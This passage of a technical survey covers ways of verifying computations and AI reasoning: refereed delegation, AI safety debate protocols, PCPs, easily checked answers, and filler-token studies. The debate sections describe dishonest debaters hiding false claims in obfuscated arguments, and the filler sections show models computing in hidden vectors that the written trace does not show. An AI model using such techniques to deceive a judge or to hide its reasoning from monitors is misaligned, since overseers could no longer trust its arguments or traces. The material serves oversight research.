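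If a trace records only changes, each server has to supplement it with fingerprints of the whole configuration for this search to work. Each token contains only the machine's state, one symbol and one move, so two servers may write the same token at step 500,000 even though their tapes differ.

The protocol also depends on at least one server being honest. If all the servers give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. If they give different wrong answers, the search exposes all but one of them and the client accepts the answer that remains, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde*.

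Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a single-round protocol that needs no assumption about hashing but covers only problems that circuits of fairly low depth can solve.

*Verde* adapts the method to training and running neural networks. The referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverge, and then the first operation within that step at which they diverge, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Fingerprinting the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes around 15 seconds, so the providers save only some of the states and recompute the others if a dispute arises. With 20 saved states per level of the search, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the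 training.

Rounding is a greater problem here than for the replay checks that tolerate small differences. A single different bit changes the fingerprint, so two honest providers with different graphics processors would appear to disagree. Arun and colleagues solve this with a software library that fixes the order of the additions. The library slows a model with a billion parameters by about 60 per cent, and at least two providers still have to run the whole computation.

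### Debates about human judgements

To settle a dispute, the referee must be able to carry out the disputed step. In a literature review, that step may be deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and nobody has an exact rule for that. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The paper builds on a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

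In the original theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than the computation itself takes, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must still be able to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The table lists three versions for a computation that takes T steps, uses S cells of memory, and makes oracle queries of length l. The last two columns leave out constant factors.

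| Version | What the first debater provides | Judge's time | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | The configuration in the middle of each disputed interval | S log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination | The full transcript | l log T | A fixed number |
| Uncertain judgements | A transcript with a probability for each step | K² + l log T | K² |

The first version resembles the binary search of Canetti and colleagues, except that the second debater chooses which half to dispute. In the second version, the first debater writes out the computation, the second debater names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge can read selected parts of the transcript and question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. No accusation succeeds if the transcript is correct, but if the claim is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent can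 find it by running the computation. A judge could therefore assess a contract of any length with the same number of human judgements.

The third version allows for human raters who disagree. Suppose the first debater leaves a study out of a review and estimates that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If the second debater objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with the estimate. K measures how strongly the outcome depends on such answers. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ for every question, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, and the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

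Even a fixed number of questions can be large. The published protocol has the judge draw

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

samples, which is about 20 million for K = 1. A proof with tighter constants would presumably need fewer, but the theorem concerns how the effort grows, not how much a debate would cost today.

All three versions assume that careful people could in principle check the entire argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see the need for a full human-checkable transcript as a key limitation, because a powerful system might reach correct conclusions for which no transcript of manageable length exists.

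### Errors that neither debater can find

Debaters can argue about much longer computations if they are allowed to break a claim into smaller claims without writing out all the details. But a dishonest debater can then choose smaller claims that nobody can check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a number with many hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run an efficient test that shows the number is composite without revealing a divisor. The dishonest debater divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a divisor, which is infeasible for a number this large. Picking a range at random and dividing it again only repeats the problem. If the number were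 8,051, the opponent could find the divisor 83 and point to the range that contains it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into q smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false claims. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimate. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses otherwise.

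In the composite number example, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This rejects the prover's conclusion completely but gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover cannot locate the divisor either, it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another split of the same kind, the error is at most 0.01, so the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

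An honest prover, however, must be able to win with a correct argument. The theorem guarantees this under two assumptions:

- **Provability:** the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that may come up.
- **Stability:** if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ.

For example, if two-thirds of all studies support a drug, the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, whose first version defined stability through conditional probabilities.

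With d levels of division, the honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most

P(correct answer)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error. To do this, the estimator needs a circuit whose size grows like q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² and which may consult the prover's strategy at every gate. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten claims per round, so q has to be small.

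A long exact derivation fits these conditions poorly. If the debaters repeatedly split a trace of a million steps in half, d is about 20. Both halves must be right, so two separate errors of probability ε can add up to 2ε, and ρ is 2. The guaranteed payoff is only 1/2^21, about one in two million. For η to be smaller than that, 1/η² must exceed four trillion, and writing out the million steps would take far less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim savings over a full transcript only when ρ is much smaller than q, as it can be for a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence.

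*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to using two debaters because the method assumes that both are equally capable and one is truthful. It shows that a single prover can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover then has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result, so the verifier can find the fraud by checking about 1/ε answers. If the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. One way to make a computation more robust is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer.

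### Re-encoding a trace so that errors spread

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof that a verifier can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, states that every "yes" instance of an NP problem has such a proof. The prover must re-encode the ordinary witness so that any attempt to prove a false claim fails in many places. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses checksums for a related purpose. It splits a long run into shorter ones at intermediate configurations, and the checksums help turn one false claim about a short run into many violated conditions.

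Error-correcting codes spread out errors of this kind. Suppose the message is the numbers 3 and 5. The sender treats them as the values of the line 3 + 2x at x = 0 and x = 1, and sends the line's values modulo 11 at every point from 0 to 10. If the second number changes to 6, the line becomes 3 + 3x, and 10 of the 11 values change, because two different lines agree in at most one place. Reed–Solomon codes do the same for longer messages, using polynomials of higher degree.

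Encoding a finished trace does not reveal whether its steps are right, however, because a prover can encode a false trace just as neatly as a true one. The checking must therefore happen inside the code. Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, do this with circuits that detect errors in their own operation. Their proof shows that some input makes a given circuit output 0, and the prover constructs it in four stages:

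1. Run the circuit on such an input and write down the value of every bit at every moment.
2. Build a second circuit that checks this transcript. One of its outputs gives the original circuit's result, and each of the others is 0 if a particular gate worked correctly.
3. Convert the checking circuit into a larger one that performs the same computation on encoded data. Extra "detector" bits show whether the data still fit the code.
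4. Run the larger circuit and write down its transcript, which is the proof.

The verifier picks a random gate, detector bit or output bit. It tests whether the gate worked correctly, or whether the detector or output bit is 0. Each test reads only a constant number of bits.

If the original claim is false, every possible transcript from the first stage contains a wrong gate or a result of 1, so the checking circuit has at least one nonzero output. The encoding turns even one nonzero output into many nonzero output bits. To hide them, the prover would have to alter many bits during the run, which would make many gate or detector tests fail. A prover could also start from data far from any valid encoding, but further tests on the input detect this.

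For every ε > 0, the construction turns a circuit of size s into a proof of at most s^(1+ε) bits. If the claim is true, some proof passes all m tests, where m is proportional to the length of the proof. If the claim is false, every proof fails at least a fraction

1/(log m)^O(1/ε)

of them. The verifier can detect a false claim almost with certainty by repeating the random test a number of times that grows only like a power of log m.

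A smaller ε shortens the proof but also lowers the guaranteed fraction of tests that fail. With ε = 0.1, a circuit of size one million has a proof of up to about four million bits. If the exponent in the formula were exactly 10, that fraction would be about one in 27 trillion, and reading the whole proof would be quicker than repeating the test until it failed. Testing saves time only for much larger computations. Older constructions are better in both respects, with proofs of length s times a power of log s and a constant number of queries. Anshu and colleagues value their construction mainly because it may help to extend the PCP theorem to quantum computers.

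Errors do not spread this way in ordinary reasoning text. A writer can put one false premise into a long argument and leave every other sentence unchanged, and each later step may still follow from the ones before it. Checking k of the T steps at random then finds the false premise with probability k/T, as in any other trace with one wrong step.

Re-encoding the text would require a circuit that checks each step, and nobody has such a circuit for human judgement. Treating the judgement as an oracle does not help, because the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023. A prover could instead encode the language model's own forward pass, which does have an explicit circuit, but the proof would show only that this model wrote this trace, which a replay check also shows.

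## Satisfiability and linear equations: answers that can be checked without the trace

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that 83 divides 8,051, however the 83 was found. Some much harder problems also have answers that are easy to check, and a verifier that receives such an answer can ignore the trace. Other answers contain no evidence that they are right, so the verifier has to check the steps in the trace.

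### Checking a short answer

Suppose a verifier takes a circuit, the circuit's input and a claimed output bit, and accepts exactly when the claim is correct. We can then evaluate the circuit by giving the verifier the claim that the output is 1. The output is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Checking a yes-or-no answer is therefore the same task as computing it. Since circuit evaluation is P-complete, no TC0 verifier can check the output bit without a trace for circuits of every size unless TC0 = P.

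The argument extends to every problem with few possible answers. Feng and colleagues study arithmetic expressions modulo a prime such as 11, where the value is a whole number from 0 to 10. Eleven copies of a verifier can test all the candidates in parallel, and the one that passes is the value. The copies make the circuit wider but hardly deeper, so the method still works if the number of candidates grows polynomially with the input. Therefore, if a TC0 circuit can check a problem's answers but no TC0 circuit can find them, the length of those answers must grow faster than log n.

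Finding the value of an expression is NC1-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NC1. To prove this, Feng and colleagues translate Boolean formulas into arithmetic:

| Boolean formula | Arithmetic expression |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − A |
| A ∧ B | A × B |
| A ∨ B | 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B) |

For example, (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) becomes

1 − (1 − 0 × (1 − 1)) × (1 − (1 − 0) × 1)

which equals 1. All intermediate values are 0 or 1, so the translation works for every prime. A TC0 verifier that could judge the bare value of an expression would thus put NC1 inside TC0.

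A trace removes the difficulty. In Feng and colleagues' format, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 11, an example is

1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 1 + 5 × 10 = 1 + 6 = 7

To check a step, a verifier compares two neighbouring expressions and recomputes one operation. If the generator had computed 5 × 10 as 5 instead of 6, its final answer would have been 6, which looks as plausible as the correct answer, 7. The copying makes the trace's length grow with the square of the expression's length. It also rules out small recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a single internal state. Feng and colleagues prove that this state must grow at least in proportion to n/log n for such a network to write these traces.

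A transformer avoids this limit because it can look back at the text. In the constructions for arithmetic and linear equations, the attention heads either copy the content of the one earlier position that meets some condition or average over all positions that meet it. The feed-forward networks multiply, select between cases and look up values in tables. Five heads per layer are enough, and the width does not grow with the input.

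### A satisfying assignment

A formula for the satisfiability problem, SAT, is usually a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Suppose A, B and C stand for "Ana attends the meeting", "Ben attends" and "Carl attends". The table shows how to check the assignment in which Ana and Carl attend and Ben does not.

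| | Condition | Clause | True because |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana or Ben attends | A ∨ B | Ana attends |
| 2 | If Ana attends, so does Carl | ¬A ∨ C | Carl attends |
| 3 | If Ben attends, so does Carl | ¬B ∨ C | Ben is absent |
| 4 | Ana and Ben do not both attend | ¬A ∨ ¬B | Ben is absent |

An AC0 circuit can check any such assignment. It finds each variable's value by comparing the variable's number with all positions in the assignment at once. It then evaluates each clause with one OR and combines the clauses with one large AND.

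Finding a satisfying assignment is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every satisfiable formula would prove that P = NP. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments. Modern solvers handle many formulas with far more variables, but no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

If the final assignment passes the check, it does not matter whether the solver drew a false conclusion, abandoned a correct branch or guessed along the way. However, the check does not show that the assignment is the only solution. Here, Ben and Carl could also attend without Ana.

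### Solving linear equations

Feng and colleagues' other mathematical task is to solve m linear equations in m variables modulo a prime. One of their examples, modulo 11, has the solution x1 = 4, x2 = 1, x3 = 10. Substituting these values confirms it:

| Equation | Left side after substitution | Remainder modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 = 8 | 8 + 3 + 30 = 41 | 8 |
| x1 + 7x2 = 0 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 0 |
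| 2x2 + x3 = 1 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1 |

The trace finds the solution by Gaussian elimination, which removes one variable at a time from all equations but one:

| Round | Equations afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + 7x2 + 7x3 = 4; 4x3 = 7; 2x2 + x3 = 1 |
| 2 | x1 + 9x3 = 6; x2 + 6x3 = 6; 4x3 = 7 |
| 3 | x1 = 4; x2 = 1; x3 = 10 |

Each round rewrites up to m² coefficients, so the trace has on the order of m³ tokens. Checking the answer by substitution takes m² multiplications. With five variables, that is 25 multiplications, compared with a trace of about 500 tokens. The check is slightly harder than the one for SAT because it requires adding m numbers modulo 11, which TC0 circuits can do but AC0 circuits cannot for large m.

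All the systems in this task have exactly one solution, so values that pass the check must be the right answer. Without that guarantee, substitution would show only that the values are a solution. A generator could also prove uniqueness by supplying the inverse of the coefficient matrix. A TC0 verifier could still check this by multiplying the two matrices and comparing the result with the identity matrix.

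The solution of a linear system can also encode a trace. To show that solving such systems is NC1-hard, Feng and colleagues write the run of a finite automaton as equations. For each state and each number of symbols read, a variable is 1 if the automaton is in that state after reading that many symbols and 0 otherwise. Each equation sets a variable equal to the sum of the variables for the states that lead to it. For 1,000 shuffles of five objects, this gives 1,001 × 120 = 120,120 variables, whose values record every running product. Substituting these values into the equations therefore checks every step of the permutation trace.

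Another variable, x\*, is the sum of the variables for the final states that count as "yes", so it is 1 exactly when the automaton accepts. If the generator reports only x\*, the answer is a single bit again and the verifier has to solve the word problem. How easy the answer is to check therefore depends on how much of the solution the generator must report.

### Which linear problem is P-complete

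Merrill and Sabharwal list solving "linear equalities" among the P-complete problems. The problem is P-complete when the solution must have no negative variables. Without this condition, it is in NC2, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows like (log n)².

NC2 is part of NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, treat a problem's P-completeness as evidence that it has no such fast parallel method. If plain linear systems were P-complete, every problem in P would be in NC, which would settle the main open question of their field, whether P equals NC.

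The condition matters because it lets a system express AND gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the following inequalities force c to equal a AND b:

c ≤ a,  c ≤ b,  c ≥ a + b − 1,  c ≥ 0

An extra nonnegative variable turns an inequality into an equation, so c ≤ a becomes c + s = a with s ≥ 0. A NOT gate is the equation c = 1 − a. A system of this kind can therefore encode a whole circuit, and its solution contains the value of every gate. Substituting the solution into the equations checks every gate, although checking the output bit without the other gate values would be as hard as any problem in P.

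Feng and colleagues work modulo a prime, where "nonnegative" has no useful meaning, so their linear equations have no nonnegativity constraint. They therefore claim NC1-hardness, not P-completeness.

### Experiments on both kinds of answer

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers, with a width of 256 and four attention heads, on a million examples per dataset. The expressions had four to six operators, and the systems of equations had three to five variables. In two further tasks, the models had to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of up to 100 numbers and the edit distance between two strings.

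Three-layer models that wrote out the worked solution were almost perfect on all four tasks at every input size. Models that answered directly fell furthest behind on equations. Giving them more layers, up to five, usually helped, but their accuracy still dropped sharply as the inputs grew.

Feng and colleagues scored only the final answer, but a correct answer is stronger evidence of correct intermediate steps for some tasks than for others. In arithmetic modulo 11, a random guess has a 1 in 11 chance of matching the value of an expression and a 1 in 161,051 chance of solving a linear system in five variables. A model that solves nearly every such system must therefore have done most of the elimination correctly.

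This difference matters for a test in which they damaged the training data for expressions with ten operators. At a damage rate of 30 per cent, they left out 30 per cent of the intermediate steps and replaced one token in 30 per cent of the rest.

| Damage rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final answer | 100% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 95.8% |

Training clearly works even when some steps are bad. But the scores don't show whether the models also learned to skip steps or write wrong ones, because a model can do either and still reach the right value.

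In another test, a model trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators still did well with 16 to 18. Those expressions are at most a fifth longer than the longest in training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on much longer ones.

### Supplied witnesses and self-written traces

A one-pass verifier covers a much larger class of problems if someone else may choose the string it checks. Call a problem "checkable" if some TC0 verifier accepts at least one polynomial-length string for every input with the answer "yes", and none for any other input. The checkable problems are exactly those in NP:

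- **Every checkable problem is in NP.** A TC0 verifier runs in polynomial time, so it already meets the definition of an NP verifier.
- **Every problem in NP is checkable.** Let M be a polynomial-time verifier for the problem. The supplied string consists of a witness that M accepts, followed by the configuration table of M's run. A shallow circuit can check the table, the copy of the input in its first row, and that the run ends in acceptance.

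Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers that write their own polynomial-length traces can solve exactly the problems in P. The check may be equally shallow whether the transformer writes the trace or is given a witness. But a deterministic transformer has to compute each token from the text so far, while a supplied witness may begin with an assignment that nobody knows how to derive in polynomial time.

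| | Self-written trace | Supplied witness |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tokens | The model, by a fixed rule | Anyone |
| Strings that pass for one input | Exactly one | None, one or many |
| Evidence for "no" | A trace that ends in "reject" | No string passes |
| Problems covered | P | NP |

If P ≠ NP, no transformer with polynomial-length traces can find a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula, even though a single pass can check a given assignment. Random sampling alone does not solve this problem. The definition of NP requires only that a valid string exists, not that any generator is likely to write it. If a formula has 100 variables and only one satisfying assignment, a model that sets the variables by coin flips has less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of writing it.

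### A single solution that is hard to find

The gap between writing and checking remains even if each formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the satisfiable formulas in Unique-SAT, the version of SAT restricted to formulas with at most one satisfying assignment. The meeting problem has exactly one satisfying assignment if Ben falls ill, because Ana and Carl must then attend.

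In the satisfiability example, each step of a trace sets one variable. The verifier checks that every variable has a value, that no variable has two different values, and that every clause is true. These checks take little computation, and the verifier is sound and complete.

A theorem by Valiant and Vazirani from the 1980s implies that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves Unique-SAT unless RP = NP. RP contains the problems with a fast randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. If RP and NP differ, as is widely believed, no efficient generator can write the correct trace for every formula in the example.

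The gap depends on the verifier checking only complete assignments. If it could instead reject a trace at the first variable with the wrong value, a generator could set the first variable to true, query the verifier, switch to false if rejected, and continue with the next variable. For 100 variables, it would need at most 200 queries. Balcan and colleagues point out that this method turns any such verifier into a generator if there are few possible next steps. An efficient verifier of this kind therefore cannot exist for Unique-SAT unless RP = NP.

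In Unique-SAT, the complete answer is easy to check, but judging a single guess is as hard as solving the problem. The reverse is true of expression evaluation, where each step is easy to check but the answer alone is not.

Balcan and colleagues also describe a version with a gap even for verifiers that reject the first wrong step. In this version, one step sets all the variables, so there are 2ⁿ possible steps for n variables, too many for the generator to try.

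### Proving that no solution exists

Solutions are often easy to check, but "there is no solution" is a one-bit answer. One of Feng and colleagues' examples asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence of

103, 107, 109, 112, 101, 103, 105, 107, 115, 109, 111, 113, 102

The answer is 7. The subsequence 101, 103, 105, 107, 109, 111, 113 proves that the length is at least 7, but it doesn't rule out a longer subsequence.

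The trace proves both. It labels each number with the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there:

1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 2

Each number's label is larger than the labels of all smaller numbers to its left. The labels therefore increase along any increasing subsequence, and since they only go up to 7, no increasing subsequence can have more than 7 numbers.

Linear systems also have short proofs that no solution exists. For the equations x1 + 2x2 = 3 and 2x1 + 4x2 = 7, twice the first minus the second gives 0 = −1. The multipliers 2 and −1 are the witness. Every linear system without a solution has such multipliers, and a similar theorem, Farkas' lemma, covers systems that require nonnegative solutions.

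Nobody knows a comparable witness for unsatisfiable formulas. A failed assignment rules out only itself. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. If every unsatisfiable formula had a polynomial-length witness that a polynomial-time verifier could check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

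Unsatisfiable formulas have proofs that a verifier can check step by step, but these may be very long. The classic method is resolution, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, removes that variable, and joins what is left. For example, it derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, because at least one of B and C must be true whether or not A is. A refutation is a list of such steps that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true.

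In the original meeting problem, suppose Carl is unavailable. This adds the clause ¬C as number 5, and three steps refute the formula:

| Clause | Content | Derived from | Variable removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B ∨ C | 1 and 2 | A |
| 7 | C | 3 and 6 | B |
| 8 | Empty | 5 and 7 | C |

Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, and the usual SAT solvers in effect produce one when their search fails. A verifier checks each step of the refutation by reading three clauses, and an AC0 circuit can check all the steps at once. A record of the search is unnecessary if the solver finds a satisfying assignment, but if it finds none, the record is the proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

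The pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. For ten holes, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person can see at once that there are too many pigeons, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the formula's shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

The limit comes from the rule, since Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas have polynomial-length refutations if a proof may also define new variables. The new variables describe a rearrangement that removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole. Richer rules can therefore shorten a trace greatly while keeping each step easy to check. But if NP ≠ coNP, every sound set of rules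 that a polynomial-time verifier can check leaves some unsatisfiable formulas without polynomial-length proofs.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem gives an idea of the sizes involved. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They used one variable per number and two clauses per triple. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause forbids colouring all three red, and the other forbids all three blue.

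Heule and colleagues' solvers took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a program then checked. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can reconstruct the full proof. The proof format allows some steps that resolution does not, including introducing new variables.

By contrast, a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes one bit per number, or less than a kilobyte. The proof that no valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 was about 200 billion times as long, though a much shorter proof may exist. Checking the proof establishes that the formula is unsatisfiable. Someone still has to confirm that the formula expresses the original question, but this is much easier because the clauses follow a simple pattern.

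## Filler tokens and unfaithful explanations: when the written steps are not the computation

A program can check a resolution refutation or a list of permutation products without knowing how the model produced it. A valid trace therefore proves that the answer is correct, but it may give no information about how the model reached that answer.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The transformers in the expressivity theorems rely on the traces they write. But a trained model might write the same steps when its internal vectors already contain the answer, or it might compute the answer in vectors that never appear in the text.

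### Dots in place of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested the extreme case, in which the trace is a row of dots. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of digit strings contains three that add up to zero modulo 10 in every column. In the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27, the strings B, C and D qualify because their columns add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

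The written solution adds up all the pairs, which leaves only the search for a matching third string:

| Pair | Sum modulo 10 | String that would complete it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A, C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A, D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B, C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B, D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C, D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

No row depends on another, so a transformer doesn't have to write any of them down. Each filler dot can handle one pair of strings. One layer adds the two strings, the next checks whether a third string completes the sum, and the final position checks whether this held for any dot.

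In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that add up to zero. Every digit has been shifted by an amount given only in the last input token, so the model cannot start counting while it reads the list. The filler is the question repeated, with dots in between.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. In the filler condition, half the examples had written steps and half had filler tokens. On 3SUM, the models without intermediate tokens made five times as many passes through the data, which should have favoured them.

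| Tokens before the answer | 3SUM, 12 strings of 3 digits | 2SUM-Transform |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100% | 95.1% |
| Filler | 100% | 93.6% |
| None | 66% | 78.7% |

The 66 per cent score is close to what guessing would achieve. The 2SUM figures are the best of five runs, and always choosing the most common answer would score 63 per cent. With only six strings, models learned 3SUM without any dots, so the dots mattered only once the problem was too large for the network to solve without them.

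To confirm that the model was using the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on inputs of 14 strings with 184 dots, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy with about 60 per cent of the dots, or about 110. An efficient method would need roughly that many, since 14 strings form 91 pairs.

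Models could use dots, but training them to do so was much harder. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71 per cent accuracy on 14 strings, no better than with no intermediate tokens. Training also failed in eight of nine runs when the written examples used a different method, in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. Dots cannot reproduce such a method because their computations have to run in parallel. Most human reasoning has these dependent steps, so models may not learn hidden computation well from ordinary text.

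### Blank tokens add width, not depth

Polynomially many dots only make the input longer, so the TC0 upper bound on a single forward pass still applies. Pfau and colleagues left open whether transformers with dots can compute everything in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that they can, for constant-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention.

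The proof uses the known result that TC0 consists of the problems certain logical formulas can express. These formulas refer to positions in the input and may contain "there is", "for all" and "for most". For 3SUM, the formula begins "there are positions i, j and k such that". The transformer gets n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of i, j and k, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all combinations at once.

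To test "there is a k", the blank for a given i and j averages over the n blanks that share those two values. If the condition holds for c of them, the average is c/n, and the network tests whether this exceeds 1/(2n). For "for all", the threshold is (2n − 1)/(2n), and for "most" it is 1/2. The number of layers depends on the formula and not on n. (The general method is wasteful for 3SUM, where attention can search for the third string and about n² dots are enough.)

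Numerical precision affects what a transformer can compute, with or without padding. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers reach exactly AC0 at constant precision and TC0 when the precision grows with the input.

The word problem for permutations shows the difference between dots and written steps. A transformer can solve it for any input length n by writing out the n running products, but n dots, or even n¹⁰⁰ dots, are not enough unless TC0 = NC1. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but no dot can build on the finished result of another, as each written product builds on the one before it.

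Merrill and Sabharwal also describe adding depth without writing anything, by running a block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows like log n, a padded transformer can solve everything in NC1, including the permutation problem. With (log n)^d repetitions for any fixed d, such transformers cover all of NC, the problems that can be solved quickly in parallel. Unless NC = P, they still can't solve everything that transformers with polynomial-length traces can.

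### Dots in large language models

Filler tokens, such as "1 2 3" placed before the answer, did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, both from 2023 or earlier, but they do help newer models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer without a chain of thought.

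Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in two open models, neither of which had any special training with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
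| Give the last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In a chain of equations, the model might be given x = 51 and y = 2x − 21 and have to find 3y − 79. It has to compute y = 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. A related reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, could also produce its own filler when instructed not to reason in words. On the attempts where it did, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 per cent.

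Brauer and colleagues then examined the networks with the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the token it would predict. For sums of two facts, the first fact showed up at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually present but the total was missing. An automated version, in which a language model interpreted the candidate tokens, recovered the hidden values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases.

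For the equations, the values appeared in the same order from layer to layer as without filler, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory, in which filler allows more parallel computation within a single pass but does not add sequential steps.

The vectors at the dots also affect the answer. When Brauer and colleagues replaced them with vectors from another question, the model gave that question's answer in 13 per cent of cases. More often, the replacement only made that answer more likely. These tasks have a few clear intermediate values, so it is uncertain how well the decoding would work on open-ended reasoning. Decoding also requires access to the model's internals, which someone who receives only the text doesn't have.

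### When information has to pass through the text

The padding results lead to an argument about what a trace must contain. Suppose a model answers every instance of a problem correctly, even though no single forward pass could do so.

1. If the model wrote the same trace for every input of a given length, someone could attach that trace to the input in advance, and a single pass would give the answer. The trace must therefore vary with the input.
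2. If a TC0 circuit could work out the trace from the input, that circuit followed by one forward pass would be a TC0 circuit for the whole problem. For a problem outside TC0, the trace must therefore contain something that no TC0 circuit can compute from the input.

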